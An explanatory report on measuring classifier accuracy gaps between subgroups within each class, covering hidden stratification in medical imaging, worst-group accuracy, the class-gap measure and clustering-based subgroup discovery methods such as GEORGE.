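# Measuring performance gaps between subgroups within each class, and combining them into one number

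## How a high average can hide a failing subgroup

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, which is the share of examples it labels correctly in a test set not used for training. This average can be high even when the classifier does badly on one part of the data. The images labelled "dog", for example, include greyhounds and pugs, dogs on lawns and dogs in snow, and a classifier that recognises almost all the common kinds can fail on a rare kind with little effect on its overall accuracy. Training can even favour that outcome. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give the example of lung cancer, where a learning algorithm may reach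 a higher overall accuracy by concentrating its errors on the aggressive forms when these are less common.

A class c is one of the C labels that the classifier must choose between. A subgroup g is a subset of the examples of one class. Some subgroups, such as those defined by background colour, recur in every class, while others, such as dog breeds, belong to a single class. Each pair of a class and a subgroup is a cell, which holds n(c,g) test examples. The subgroup accuracy s(c,g) is the share of these examples that the classifier puts into the correct class. The classifier does not have to identify the subgroup, so answering "dog" for a pug is correct even if it cannot tell a pug from a greyhound. Statisticians call subgroup accuracy the recall of class c within subgroup g, and medical researchers call it sensitivity when the class is "diseased".

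Suppose that the subgroups divide a class completely and without overlap, and let n(c) be the number of test examples in the whole class. Each cell contributes n(c,g) × s(c,g) correct answers. Adding these up and dividing by n(c) gives the accuracy of the class:

s(c) = Σ_g [n(c,g) / n(c)] × s(c,g)

Class accuracy is the average of the subgroup accuracies, weighted by subgroup size. Suppose a class has 2,000 test images, of which 1,900 (95%) show a common kind and 100 (5%) a rare one. The classifier recognises 97% of the common kind, or 1,843 images, and 40% of the rare kind, or 40 images. Its class accuracy is 1,883 out of 2,000, about 94%. Raising its accuracy on the rare kind from 0% to 97% would raise class accuracy by less than five points, from about 92% to 97%.

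A model with 94% accuracy on a class misclassifies 6% of it. If a subgroup makes up less than 6% of the class, the model could misclassify every example in it, so the class accuracy doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy on that subgroup.

### Scores per class and balanced classes

Overall accuracy can hide a failing class. Standard remedies include reporting accuracy for each class and taking the plain mean of the class recalls, known as balanced accuracy, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. These measures expose a class that fails as a whole, but they can still hide a failing subgroup because each class's recall is already an average over the subgroups in that class.

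*Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two classes. The classifier's recall is 0.95 on the larger class. The smaller class has two parts. One contains 90% of the class's examples and has a recall of 0.95, while the other contains 10% and has a recall of 0.10. The smaller class's overall recall is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865, and balanced accuracy is about 0.91. If both parts counted equally, the smaller class's recall would be 0.525.

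The other remedy is to balance the data so that every class has the same number of examples, but a class in a balanced dataset can still contain clusters of very different sizes. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) credits Holte and colleagues with first observing that classes contain such clusters and that the small ones are harder to learn. *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions* (2015) reports Weiss's 2010 conclusion that errors concentrate in the small clusters even when the classes are balanced, though unbalanced classes make the concentration worse.

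Each example in the language dataset MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that each class makes up almost exactly a third of the training examples. But only 1,521 of the 68,897 pairs in the "follows from it" class have a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence. Such words usually accompany contradictions in this dataset, so a model that relies on them will misclassify those 1,521 pairs and others like them. When Idrissi and colleagues trained the language model BERT on the data, its accuracy was 67.6% in the worst of the six cells formed by class and the presence or absence of a negation word. Reweighting the classes, which were already almost equal, gave 68.0%.

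Class balancing sometimes helps a weak subgroup. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes it as surprisingly powerful for this, given that it needs no subgroup labels. On CivilComments, a set of online comments in which 11% are toxic, Idrissi and colleagues raised accuracy in the worst cell from 61.3% to 67.5% by reweighting the classes. When they instead discarded examples from the larger class until the classes were the same size, that accuracy fell to 51.2%. They could tell that reweighting helped and discarding hurt only because their test comments had subgroup labels.

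### Hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term hidden stratification for this problem, in which a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs very differently. (The final version appeared in conference proceedings in April 2020, so later papers often cite it as Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020).) Epidemiologists already knew a similar problem as "spectrum effects". Labels in medical imaging are coarse. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours, and central and peripheral ones. A test set with the same coarse labels doesn't show when a model fails on one of these subgroups.

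The researchers tried three ways of measuring the effect. In schema completion, an expert draws up a fuller list of subgroups in advance and labels the test set with them. The results are easy to compare and report, but the method covers only the subgroups the expert thought of, and the labelling is expensive. They first applied it to CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in 20 classes, each with five subgroups. A network trained on the 20 class labels alone performed unevenly across the subgroups of every class, and the worst subgroup could fall more than 30 points below its class. The subgroups were all the same size, so rarity cannot explain these gaps.

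Making a subgroup rarer in the training data can lower its accuracy much more than the accuracy of its class. Removing three quarters of the dolphins lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the whole class of marine mammals fell from 69% to 65%. Accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 71%, and on their class from 87% to 82%. Assigning random class labels to a quarter of the examples also lowered accuracy, to 73% for both dolphins and mountains.

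Schema completion on hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital gave a less dramatic result, but perhaps one more useful to clinicians. The model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but a radiologist's labels showed that it detected 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. It missed about twelve fractures in all, and about seven of them were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only an eighth of the cases.

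The third dataset, MURA, contains X-rays of limbs and joints labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall AUC was 0.91, but it was 0.98 for implanted metal, which shows up brightly on an X-ray, and only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Degenerative disease was the most common of the three labelled abnormalities and implanted metal the least common, so the usual explanation, that models do worse on rare subgroups, does not fit. The labelling is a better explanation, because the original radiologists had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures.

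In error auditing, a person looks through a model's mistakes for a pattern. This takes less labour than labelling everything and can turn up subgroups that nobody listed, but it relies on the auditor noticing the pattern and can easily miss rare subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a well-known type of model on CXR-14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays. They noticed that for many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) the model missed, the X-ray showed no chest drain, which is the common treatment. In the test set, 80% of pneumothoraces had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 for the class as a whole, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model had apparently learned to detect the drain, and it did worst on untreated patients, for whom detection matters most.

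In algorithmic measurement, software clusters the test examples to look for subgroups. This worked fairly well for separating X-rays with drains from those without, but found nothing useful on MURA.

Drawing on earlier literature, the researchers identified four conditions under which they expected a model to perform poorly on a subgroup. The subgroup may have too few examples for the model to learn from. Its labels may be unreliable, as with degenerative joint disease. Its distinguishing features may be subtle, so that the model mainly learns to recognize the easier subgroups. Or it may lack a spurious feature, such as the drain, that is correlated with the label in the rest of the class but doesn't cause it. Only scarcity and unreliable labels had a controlled test, on the photographs. The medical datasets mix several conditions, and nobody varied subtlety by itself.

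The often-repeated figure of 20% is a rough indication of size, drawn from several measures that share no common scale. The paper's abstract gives relative differences "of over 20%", while its introduction gives differences of up to 20%. The medical results include sensitivity that was 7 points lower for cervical fractures and an AUC difference of 22 points between metalwork and degenerative disease. For pneumothorax, 90% of the model's positive calls were correct with a drain and 60% without, a difference of 30 points.

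Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, give two causes of low accuracy on a subgroup. The subgroup may be inherently hard because its examples resemble those of another class, in which case no model can do well on it. Or it may be rare, so that ordinary training, which minimises the average error, gives it too little weight. Low accuracy alone does not show which cause is responsible. For simple linear models, they prove that there are datasets on which ordinary training's accuracy on a subgroup approaches zero as the subgroup's share of the data approaches zero, while a method that trains for the worst subgroup gets nearly everything right.

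Not every model shows the problem. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, a study on the website of the company harrison.ai, also tested pneumothorax detection, using a network trained to detect up to 124 findings. The network's overall AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and its performance was statistically no worse in any subgroup examined than on the whole test set. This is good evidence that the drain failure is avoidable, though the study covers only one condition and the subgroups its researchers chose.

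More recent work suggests that the problem persists elsewhere. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 0.87 and its sensitivity was 0.47. Sensitivity ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across recorded categories such as sex, age and projection, and from 0.10 to 0.98 across 15 subgroups found by clustering. The second range is wider partly because the clustering used the model's own predictions. The subgroup with a sensitivity of 0.98 consists almost entirely of images that the model classified as positive, including images of healthy hearts.

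In the subgroup at the other end, mostly men with a high body-mass index, accuracy was 0.89, slightly above the overall figure, but the model missed about nine in ten of the enlarged hearts. Most people in this subgroup had normal hearts, and the model's correct answers on them kept the average high. Splitting the data by subgroup alone would have hidden this failure, which is why the data is split into cells by both subgroup and class.

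Few developers publish subgroup figures. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found information on age subgroups for fewer than 19% of devices and on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4%.

### Worst-group accuracy

Once the cells have labels, the simplest safeguard is to report worst-group accuracy, the lowest s(c,g) over all classes and subgroups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses this measure with groups defined as pairs of a label and an attribute, which this report calls cells. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

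With ordinary training, their image classifier averaged 97.3% on Waterbirds but scored 60.0% in the worst cell. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and blond men are rare, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On MultiNLI they were 82.5% and 65.7%. These models date from 2019, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. On the training data, the same models scored at least 99.9% even in the worst cell, so a developer who checked only that data would have missed the weakness.

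Worst-group accuracy doesn't show how the worst subgroup compares with the others in its class. If the worst subgroup is at 60% and the others in its class are at 62%, the whole class is hard. If the others are at 97%, the classifier can do the task but fails on one kind of example. Worst-group accuracy also depends on a single subgroup, even when there are a hundred classes. The other ninety-nine classes could become much more uneven without changing it, as long as none of their subgroups fell below the current worst. A fuller measure needs a way to express the spread of subgroup accuracies within one class, and a way to combine the spreads of many classes into one number.

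## How the subgroups of a class are chosen

The simplest measure of spread within a class is the class gap, Δ(c), the highest subgroup accuracy minus the lowest. Its value depends on how the class is divided. The same photographs of dogs can be sorted by breed, background or lighting, and each division can give a different gap. Subgroups usually come from finer labels, recorded attributes or clustering software.

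### Finer labels and recorded attributes

Some datasets, such as CIFAR-100 and Breeds, have both coarse and fine labels. Breeds is a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection and has 13 classes of ten finer labels each. A developer can train a classifier on the coarse labels and use the fine ones as ready-made subgroups. In *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) report a network whose accuracy was 54.6% on the CIFAR-100 class "aquatic mammals", but 34% on beavers and 37% on whales. The test set has 100 images of each of the five animals in the class, so the class accuracy is the plain mean of the five subgroup accuracies. Dolphins, otters and seals must therefore average about 67%, so the class gap is at least 33 points.

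A hierarchy of labels divides a class by kind of object and ignores the context in which the object appears. Zhang and colleagues describe an ImageNet classifier that fails to recognise a balance beam when no children are in the photograph. Finer labels for types of gymnastic equipment would not reveal that failure.

Recorded attributes can cover such circumstances, and crossing several attributes can expose failures that each one hides on its own. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, tested networks that classify faces as male or female. They grouped the faces by race and age and also by lighting, image quality and accessories. On the UTKFace dataset, one network was right on 92.3% of all faces. Its accuracy was 86.6% on brightly lit images, the worst group defined by a single property of the picture, and 65.9% in the worst combination of personal and pictorial attributes. (These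 groups mix men and women, and the study's "gap" of 26.4 points is overall accuracy minus that of the worst group, so it is not a class gap.)

Attributes miss whatever nobody recorded, and the recorded categories can be too coarse. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Movva and colleagues, in which the performance of clinical risk models often varied more within four commonly used ethnic groups than between them. Continuous attributes also need cut-off points, and different cut-offs produce different subgroups. Aslam and colleagues, for example, estimated lighting from the brightness of each image and divided the results into low, medium and high. Five attributes with three values each give 243 combinations per class, many of which will be almost empty, so the study ranks only groups above a minimum size.

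Clustering needs no labels beyond the class. A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and images that the network treats alike tend to have similar numbers. Software can use these numbers to divide a class into clusters of similar images, which may reveal a subgroup that nobody thought to record. But the clusters have no names and may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Zhang and colleagues compared the subgroups found by several methods in CIFAR-100 with the true finer labels, using a similarity score on which 100 is a perfect match. A method by Jain and colleagues scored 3.1, and Domino, a clustering method from 2022, scored 12.2. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which uses the classifier's outputs and losses to guide the search, scored 23.0.

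### Why a finer division never shrinks the gap

Suppose that someone splits a subgroup g of class c into smaller parts, and that part i has accuracy s_i. Just as class accuracy is the size-weighted average of the subgroup accuracies, s(c,g) is the size-weighted average of the accuracies of its parts. An average cannot lie above its highest component or below its lowest one, so

lowest s_i ≤ s(c,g) ≤ highest s_i

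If the best subgroup of the class is split, at least one part has an accuracy at least as high as that of the whole subgroup. If it isn't split, its accuracy doesn't change. So the highest subgroup accuracy in the new division is at least as high as before and, by the same reasoning, the lowest is at least as low. The class gap is the highest accuracy minus the lowest, so it cannot be smaller than before.

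For example, suppose a class has two subgroups with accuracies of 90% and 80%, a gap of 10 points. If the second subgroup consists of two equal halves at 95% and 65%, separating them raises the gap to 30 points, even though the classifier's answers are the same.

The gap depends on how the class is divided. If the class is left whole, the gap is zero. If every subgroup holds one example, each subgroup's accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so the gap is 100 points whenever the class contains at least one success and one error. A class with 94% accuracy can therefore have a gap of 0 or 100 points.

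Even when the number of subgroups is fixed at two, the gap can reach 100 points if one subgroup contains all the correctly classified examples and the other contains all the errors. This matters for clustering because some methods use the classifier's own predictions to form the clusters. Within a single class, dividing examples by predicted label separates the correct ones from the errors exactly.

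Gaps are therefore comparable only when the same test examples are divided in the same way. Two classifiers can be compared on one division, but a gap between ten dog breeds and a gap between two backgrounds measure different things. The proof covers only nested divisions, in which every new subgroup lies inside an old one. Replacing a division by breed with a division by background can raise or lower the gap. Sampling error in small subgroups raises the measured gap further, but the proof doesn't depend on it and would hold with unlimited test data.

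The averaging rule is also a way to check published figures. On CelebA, one of the networks that Aslam and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 89.3% on blurry photographs, but 91.4% in the worst combination of attributes. If the combinations had divided up all the blurry photographs, at least one would have scored 89.3% or less. Probably the weakest combinations fell below the minimum size, or the combinations left out blur.

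The same study keeps its group definitions fixed when it retests a model after an attempted repair, so a change in the gap cannot come from regrouping the data. On UTKFace, training for the worst group reduced the gap it measures from 26.4 to 16.7 points. About seven points of that reduction came from higher accuracy in the worst group and about three from lower overall accuracy.

### GEORGE: clustering each class

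Sohoni and colleagues published GEORGE in 2020 as a method to measure and reduce hidden stratification without subgroup labels. It first trains an ordinary classifier on the class labels. It then takes the network's representation of each example from the layer just before the output, compresses it to fewer dimensions, and clusters each class separately.

The researchers found that standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, which were frequently the rare subgroups with low accuracy. Using more clusters helped find them, but using too many produced spurious clusters and made the worst-case results too pessimistic, which is consistent with the splitting argument. Their procedure therefore chooses the number of clusters automatically, using a score for how well separated the clusters are. It then splits the clusters further to look for small ones and filters out those that seem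 spurious.

In the last step, GEORGE trains a new classifier with the clusters standing in for subgroups. It minimises the average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure answers) in whichever cluster currently has the highest average, rather than the average loss over all examples. It also uses accuracy in the worst cluster to choose which version of the model to keep.

A network's internal representations can help identify subgroups because its final layer computes the answer from the representation alone. If two subgroups had the same distribution of representations, the network would be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ, and a larger difference in accuracy requires a larger separation. In principle, this makes the subgroups with the largest accuracy gaps the easiest to separate, though a clustering program may still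 draw its boundaries elsewhere.

The researchers had true subgroup labels for their test datasets, so they could check the clusters. The table shows the results for the ordinary classifier, before the retraining step. In U-MNIST, the task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the researchers removed 95% of the 8s from the training data.

| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster | Worst true subgroup |
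|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| U-MNIST | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

The worst cluster clearly showed a problem on Waterbirds and CelebA but understated it by 13 and 16 points, respectively. On U-MNIST, it slightly overstated the problem. Mixed clusters help explain the understatement. In the CelebA training data, the software consistently found a cluster containing most of the blond men, but blond men could make up as little as 14% of it. The accuracy of such a cluster is an average over the failing subgroup and many other photographs.

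The choice of representation also matters. When the researchers clustered CelebA using representations from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, they found a cluster that was at least 93% blond men. The ordinary classifier's accuracy in the worst cluster was now 33.9%, below its 40.3% accuracy in the worst true subgroup. But BiT worked less well on the other datasets, and the automatic score for cluster quality wrongly suggested that it was unsuitable for CelebA.

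Retraining on the original clusters raised accuracy in the worst true subgroup from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. With the BiT clusters, worst-subgroup accuracy on CelebA reached 87.3%, close to the 89.3% that the same kind of training achieved with true subgroup labels.

Clustering also revealed a subgroup that the researchers had not listed. In a collection of skin images, they knew that many harmless lesions appeared beside a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, the clustering also divided the harmless lesions without a patch. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each of the others. The classifier's AUC for separating harmless from malignant lesions was 0.957 overall, 0.922 when the harmless lesions were only those without a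 patch, and 0.875 when they were only those that had needed a biopsy.

### Scoring a discovered partition

Most real datasets have no true subgroup labels to check the clusters against. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, proposed two scores for this situation. The first is the performance gap of a partition S:

Δ(S) = max M(s) − min M(s)

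M(s) is the model's performance on subgroup s, usually its accuracy. The formula resembles the class gap, but these subgroups divide the whole test set and can contain examples of every class.

A large gap alone is poor evidence of a good partition, since separating right answers from wrong ones would give the largest gap possible. The second score, average purity, therefore measures whether the members of a subgroup have something in common. For each recorded attribute value a, such as "female", it considers the subgroups in which a is the majority value and takes the highest value of

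n(s,a) / (n(s) + c)

where n(s,a) is the number of examples in subgroup s with that value and n(s) is the size of the subgroup. Average purity is the mean of these results over the attribute values. The constant c (here a correction term, not a class) penalises tiny subgroups. If c were 9, a subgroup of one woman would score 0.1, while a subgroup of 900 women would score 0.99.

The researchers used a simplified version of Domino, which clusters images using both the classifier's predictions and representations from CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and text. As they increased the weight given to the predictions, the gap grew before purity began to fall, and they chose the weight just before purity dropped sharply. They always set the number of subgroups to 15.

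To test the method, researchers added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, each correlated with the disease label during training. An analysis based on only one mark missed the larger gap caused by the other. Clustering, without information about either mark, found subgroups whose accuracies matched those of the true subgroups.

The results on unaltered images are harder to interpret. On chest X-rays, clustering consistently found subgroups with less than 60% accuracy, while most subgroups were at about 90%. On images of skin lesions, it found a subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions with 5% accuracy. The model must have classified at least 680 of the benign lesions as malignant, so the subgroup consists mostly of false alarms. This is useful to know, but a method that clusters images partly by the model's predictions is likely to group false alarms together.

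Purity only measures common features that someone has recorded. The skin-lesion subgroups scored well because the dataset records visual features such as colour and area. The X-ray subgroups scored poorly on sex, age and ethnicity, but they may still share a feature that the dataset doesn't record, or they may have none in common.

### Discovered subgroups compared with recorded ones

In their 2026 study of enlarged hearts, Bissoto and colleagues compared 15 subgroups discovered by clustering with 17 defined by recorded information. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered subgroups and from 0.80 to 0.94 across the recorded ones. The researchers conclude that clustering exposes larger disparities than the usual analysis.

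For accuracy, most of the difference comes from the one subgroup that the model classified almost entirely as positive. Without it, accuracy ranges from 0.76 to 0.92 across the discovered subgroups, a spread of 16 points compared with 14 for the recorded ones. Sensitivity supports the researchers' conclusion more strongly, because without that subgroup it still ranges from 0.10 to 0.77, about three times the spread across the recorded subgroups.

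Part of the remaining difference may come from how finely each method divides the data. The discovered subgroups contain 223 to 4,354 images each, and the recorded ones 711 to 18,894. The study uses the recorded attributes one at a time, so it compares 15 discovered subgroups with several much coarser divisions. Combining the recorded attributes to make about 15 subgroups would be a fairer comparison. The share of patients with enlarged hearts also varied more across the discovered subgroups (8% to 61%) than across the recorded ones (10% to 24%). This variation affects accuracy but not sensitivity.

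Many of the discovered subgroups had recognisable features, most often the direction of the X-ray or the presence of medical devices, but others remained unexplained. Two subgroups, both associated with medical devices, differed by 24 points in sensitivity, and nothing in the records explained why. The researchers suggest that specialists should examine such cases.

The subgroups also changed with the representation. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images and text, the performance gaps were similar, but four of the 15 subgroups were associated with lung disease, whereas none had been before. A developer who wants to compare two classifiers should therefore cluster the test set once and use the same clusters for both.

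### Fixing a minimum size instead of a list

A developer can also evaluate a model without listing subgroups. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, fix only a minimum size α, such as 20% of the population, and a set of attributes Z. They then measure how badly the model performs on the worst subpopulation of at least that size that can be defined using those attributes.

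The calculation takes the expected loss for each combination of attribute values, ranks the combinations from worst to best, and averages the loss over the worst α share of the population. In finance, the same calculation is called conditional value-at-risk and describes the worst part of a range of possible losses.

Suppose the attributes divide a class into three subgroups, and the loss is the error rate. The first subgroup makes up 5% of the class and has an error rate of 60%. The second makes up 15% and has an error rate of 20%, and the third makes up the remaining 80% and has an error rate of 5%. With α at 10%, the worst subpopulation contains all of the first subgroup and a third of the second, so its error rate is 40%. With α at 20%, it contains all of the first two subgroups, and its error rate is 30%.

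The calculation can also start from an error limit and find the smallest α that meets it. If a developer can accept an error rate of up to 30%, that α is 20%. Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness, because every subpopulation of at least that size, defined by the chosen attributes, stays within the limit.

Nobody observes the expected loss for each combination of attributes, so the researchers train a second model to predict it from part of the test data. They then compute the worst-case average on the rest and correct for the second model's errors. The attributes can be continuous, so age needs no cut-off points. The method also accounts for combinations of attributes. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, for instance, prediction errors varied significantly once the researchers considered age and race together.

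They suggest using a known group to guide the choice of size. For example, to protect patients of every race aged 50 or over in the warfarin data, a developer could set α to 5%, the share of the smallest such racial group.

A minimum size stops subgroups from shrinking to single examples, but the choice of attributes still matters. The measure is most conservative when Z includes everything about an example, even its correct label. The class in the example above has an overall error rate of 10%. With α at 20%, the worst subpopulation would then contain all the errors and an equal number of successes, so its error rate would be 50%. Any classifier with the same class accuracy would get the same result, so the measure would provide no information beyond class accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues similarly object that it is "rather pessimistic" to guard against arbitrary subpopulations of a minimum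 size. The members of the worst one may have nothing in common except that the model does badly on them.

### The best subgroups for reducing a disparity

A developer who finds a gap between two subgroups may try to close it by giving them equal weight in training. Alloula and colleagues show that this can fail when the gap appears between the subgroups but has another cause. They based their experiments on a real case in which a chest X-ray model performed better for one sex. Balancing the sexes in the training data did not help. Researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and heart-monitor wires as signs of disease, and that these were distributed differently between men and women.

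The researchers recreated this pattern in four datasets. In the X-ray dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. The training data linked fluid to pacemakers, so that an image showed both or neither in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other. The test data had no such link. The other datasets used handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments. The table gives average results for two methods that reweight subgroups during training, described in terms of the X-ray example. The gap is between the two sexes, or their equivalent in the other datasets, with all classes pooled.

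| Subgroups used in training | Accuracy for the worse sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and disease | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker and disease | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Sex, pacemaker and disease | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Grouping by sex, the attribute that revealed the disparity, worked no better than grouping at random. However the training weights each sex, the disease and the pacemaker are still both present or both absent in 80% to 95% of the images, so the model can keep relying on the pacemaker. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of pacemaker and disease removes this correlation.

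To test this explanation, the researchers calculated how close each grouping could bring the training data to the test data. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Before reweighting, the divergence was 0.527. Reweighting by sex left it unchanged, reweighting by pacemaker and disease reduced it to 0.113, and reweighting by all three attributes reduced it to zero. Groupings that left a smaller difference generally led to better models.

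Finer subgroups had little effect on training. Randomly splitting each combination of pacemaker and disease into two subgroups left accuracy for the worse-performing sex almost unchanged, at 77.8%. But the same split could only widen the measured gap or leave it unchanged.

The evidence that the right grouping narrows the gap is weaker than the evidence that it raises accuracy. Most of the average gap under ordinary training comes from the handwritten digits, where the gap was 19 points. It was 5 points for the X-rays and less than 1 point for each of the other two datasets. The small increases in the gap after grouping by sex are well within the variation between runs. All the experiments involve misleading correlations that the researchers knew about in advance, so the results don't show which grouping works best when a subgroup is rare or its labels are unreliable. Alloula and colleagues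 do not recommend changing the subgroups used for evaluation. A developer in the X-ray case should still measure the gap between the sexes, even when training with groups based on pacemakers.

A discovered subgroup can sometimes serve as a proxy for the attribute behind a disparity. In the study of enlarged hearts, Bissoto and colleagues noticed many pacemakers in one of the discovered subgroups on which the model performed worst. They retrained the model to do better on that subgroup, without using pacemaker labels, and its balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The improvement is uncertain because the test covered only 200 labelled images.

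## The gap between the best and the worst subgroup of one class

As a formula, the class gap of class c is

Δ(c) = max_g s(c,g) − min_g s(c,g)

where g runs over every subgroup of the class that has test examples. This is the largest difference in accuracy between any two subgroups. If the class gap is 10 points, no two subgroups differ by more than 10 points on the test set. Error rates give the same value as accuracies, because each error rate is 100% minus an accuracy and the subtraction cancels the 100%.

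*SubgroupAccuracyDifference*, a function in the PyTorch family of machine-learning software, returns the largest difference in accuracy between any two subgroups. It pools the examples of all classes, so a developer who wants Δ(c) must pass it only the test examples of class c.

The class gap lies between 0 and 100 points. It reaches 100 only if the classifier is right about every example in one subgroup and wrong about every example in another. It is zero if all subgroups have the same accuracy, even if that accuracy is low. A classifier that answers "dog" for every photograph has an accuracy of 100% on every breed of dog and 0% on every breed of cat, so both class gaps are zero. Anyone who reports a class gap should therefore report the class accuracy too.

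For two subgroups of equal size, the class gap also measures how well someone could guess an example's subgroup knowing only whether the classifier got it right. Sohoni and colleagues give an example with accuracies of 90% and 60%. Someone who guesses the first subgroup when the classifier is right and the second when it is wrong will be correct for 90% of the first subgroup and 40% of the second, or 65% overall. That is 15 points better than chance, which is half the class gap.

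The formula uses only the highest and lowest subgroup accuracies. Suppose model A has accuracies of 95%, 94%, 93% and 60% on the four subgroups of a class, and model B has 95%, 60%, 60% and 60%. Both have a class gap of 35 points, although model A does badly on one subgroup and model B on three. The gap also doesn't depend on subgroup size, so model A's gap is 35 points whether its weakest subgroup makes up 1% of the class or 70%.

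The class gap also doesn't show which subgroup has the higher accuracy. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) gives accuracies by gender for three versions of CLIP on the image dataset COCO-GB. One version scored 89.2% for men and 83.2% for women, and another scored 92.0% for men and 93.4% for women. The paper lists these gaps as 6.00 and 1.40, and those figures alone don't show that the first version was more accurate for men and the second for women.

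A signed difference between two named subgroups would show which one does better, but someone has to choose the two in advance. Dullerud, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?*, studied networks that learn to place similar images close together. For some datasets, they subtracted the minority group's performance from the majority group's. On one dataset of faces, the majority group performed worst, so they compared the worst group with the others instead. The class gap avoids this problem because it compares whichever two subgroups have the best and worst results, but for the same reason it tends to be too large on a small test set.

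### Other measures of spread within a class

Several other measures describe how unevenly a classifier performs within a class. The table gives their values for models A and B, assuming all four subgroups are the same size.

| Measure | Model A (95, 94, 93, 60) | Model B (95, 60, 60, 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 35 points | 35 points |
| Class average minus worst | 25.5 points | 8.75 points |
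| Standard deviation | 14.7 points | 15.2 points |
| Top half minus bottom half | 18 points | 17.5 points |
| Worst accuracy divided by best | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Highest error rate divided by lowest | 8 | 8 |

Only the class average minus the worst subgroup's accuracy separates the two models clearly, and it is lower for model B, which gets 60% on three quarters of the class. The class gap is the sum of two distances, from the best subgroup to the average and from the average to the worst. These are 9.5 and 25.5 points for model A, and 26.25 and 8.75 points for model B. Class accuracy, 85.5% for model A and 68.75% for model B, distinguishes the models more directly than any measure of spread.

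Average minus worst measures how far the published accuracy overstates performance on the weakest subgroup. It also depends less on one unusually easy subgroup than the class gap does. If model B's best subgroup accuracy rose from 95% to 100%, its class gap would rise by 5 points, but its average minus worst would rise by only 1.25 points.

Its weakness is that the average depends on subgroup sizes in the test set. Suppose model A's weakest subgroup makes up 5% of the class and the other three split the rest equally. Class accuracy is then 92.3%, and average minus worst is 32.3 points. If the weakest subgroup makes up 70% of the class, class accuracy is 70.2% and the measure falls to 10.2 points, although the classifier misclassifies far more people. Taking the plain mean of the subgroup accuracies removes this dependence. *Change is Hard* (2023) calls the average accuracy on a dataset with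 equal groups "adjusted accuracy", to distinguish it from accuracy over all examples.

The standard deviation takes every subgroup into account. *Better May Not Be Fairer* (2022) uses a version weighted by subgroup size to measure how much image classifiers rely on the background. In the notation used here, it is

σ(c) = √( Σ_g n(c,g) × [s(c,g) − s(c)]² / [n(c) − 1] )

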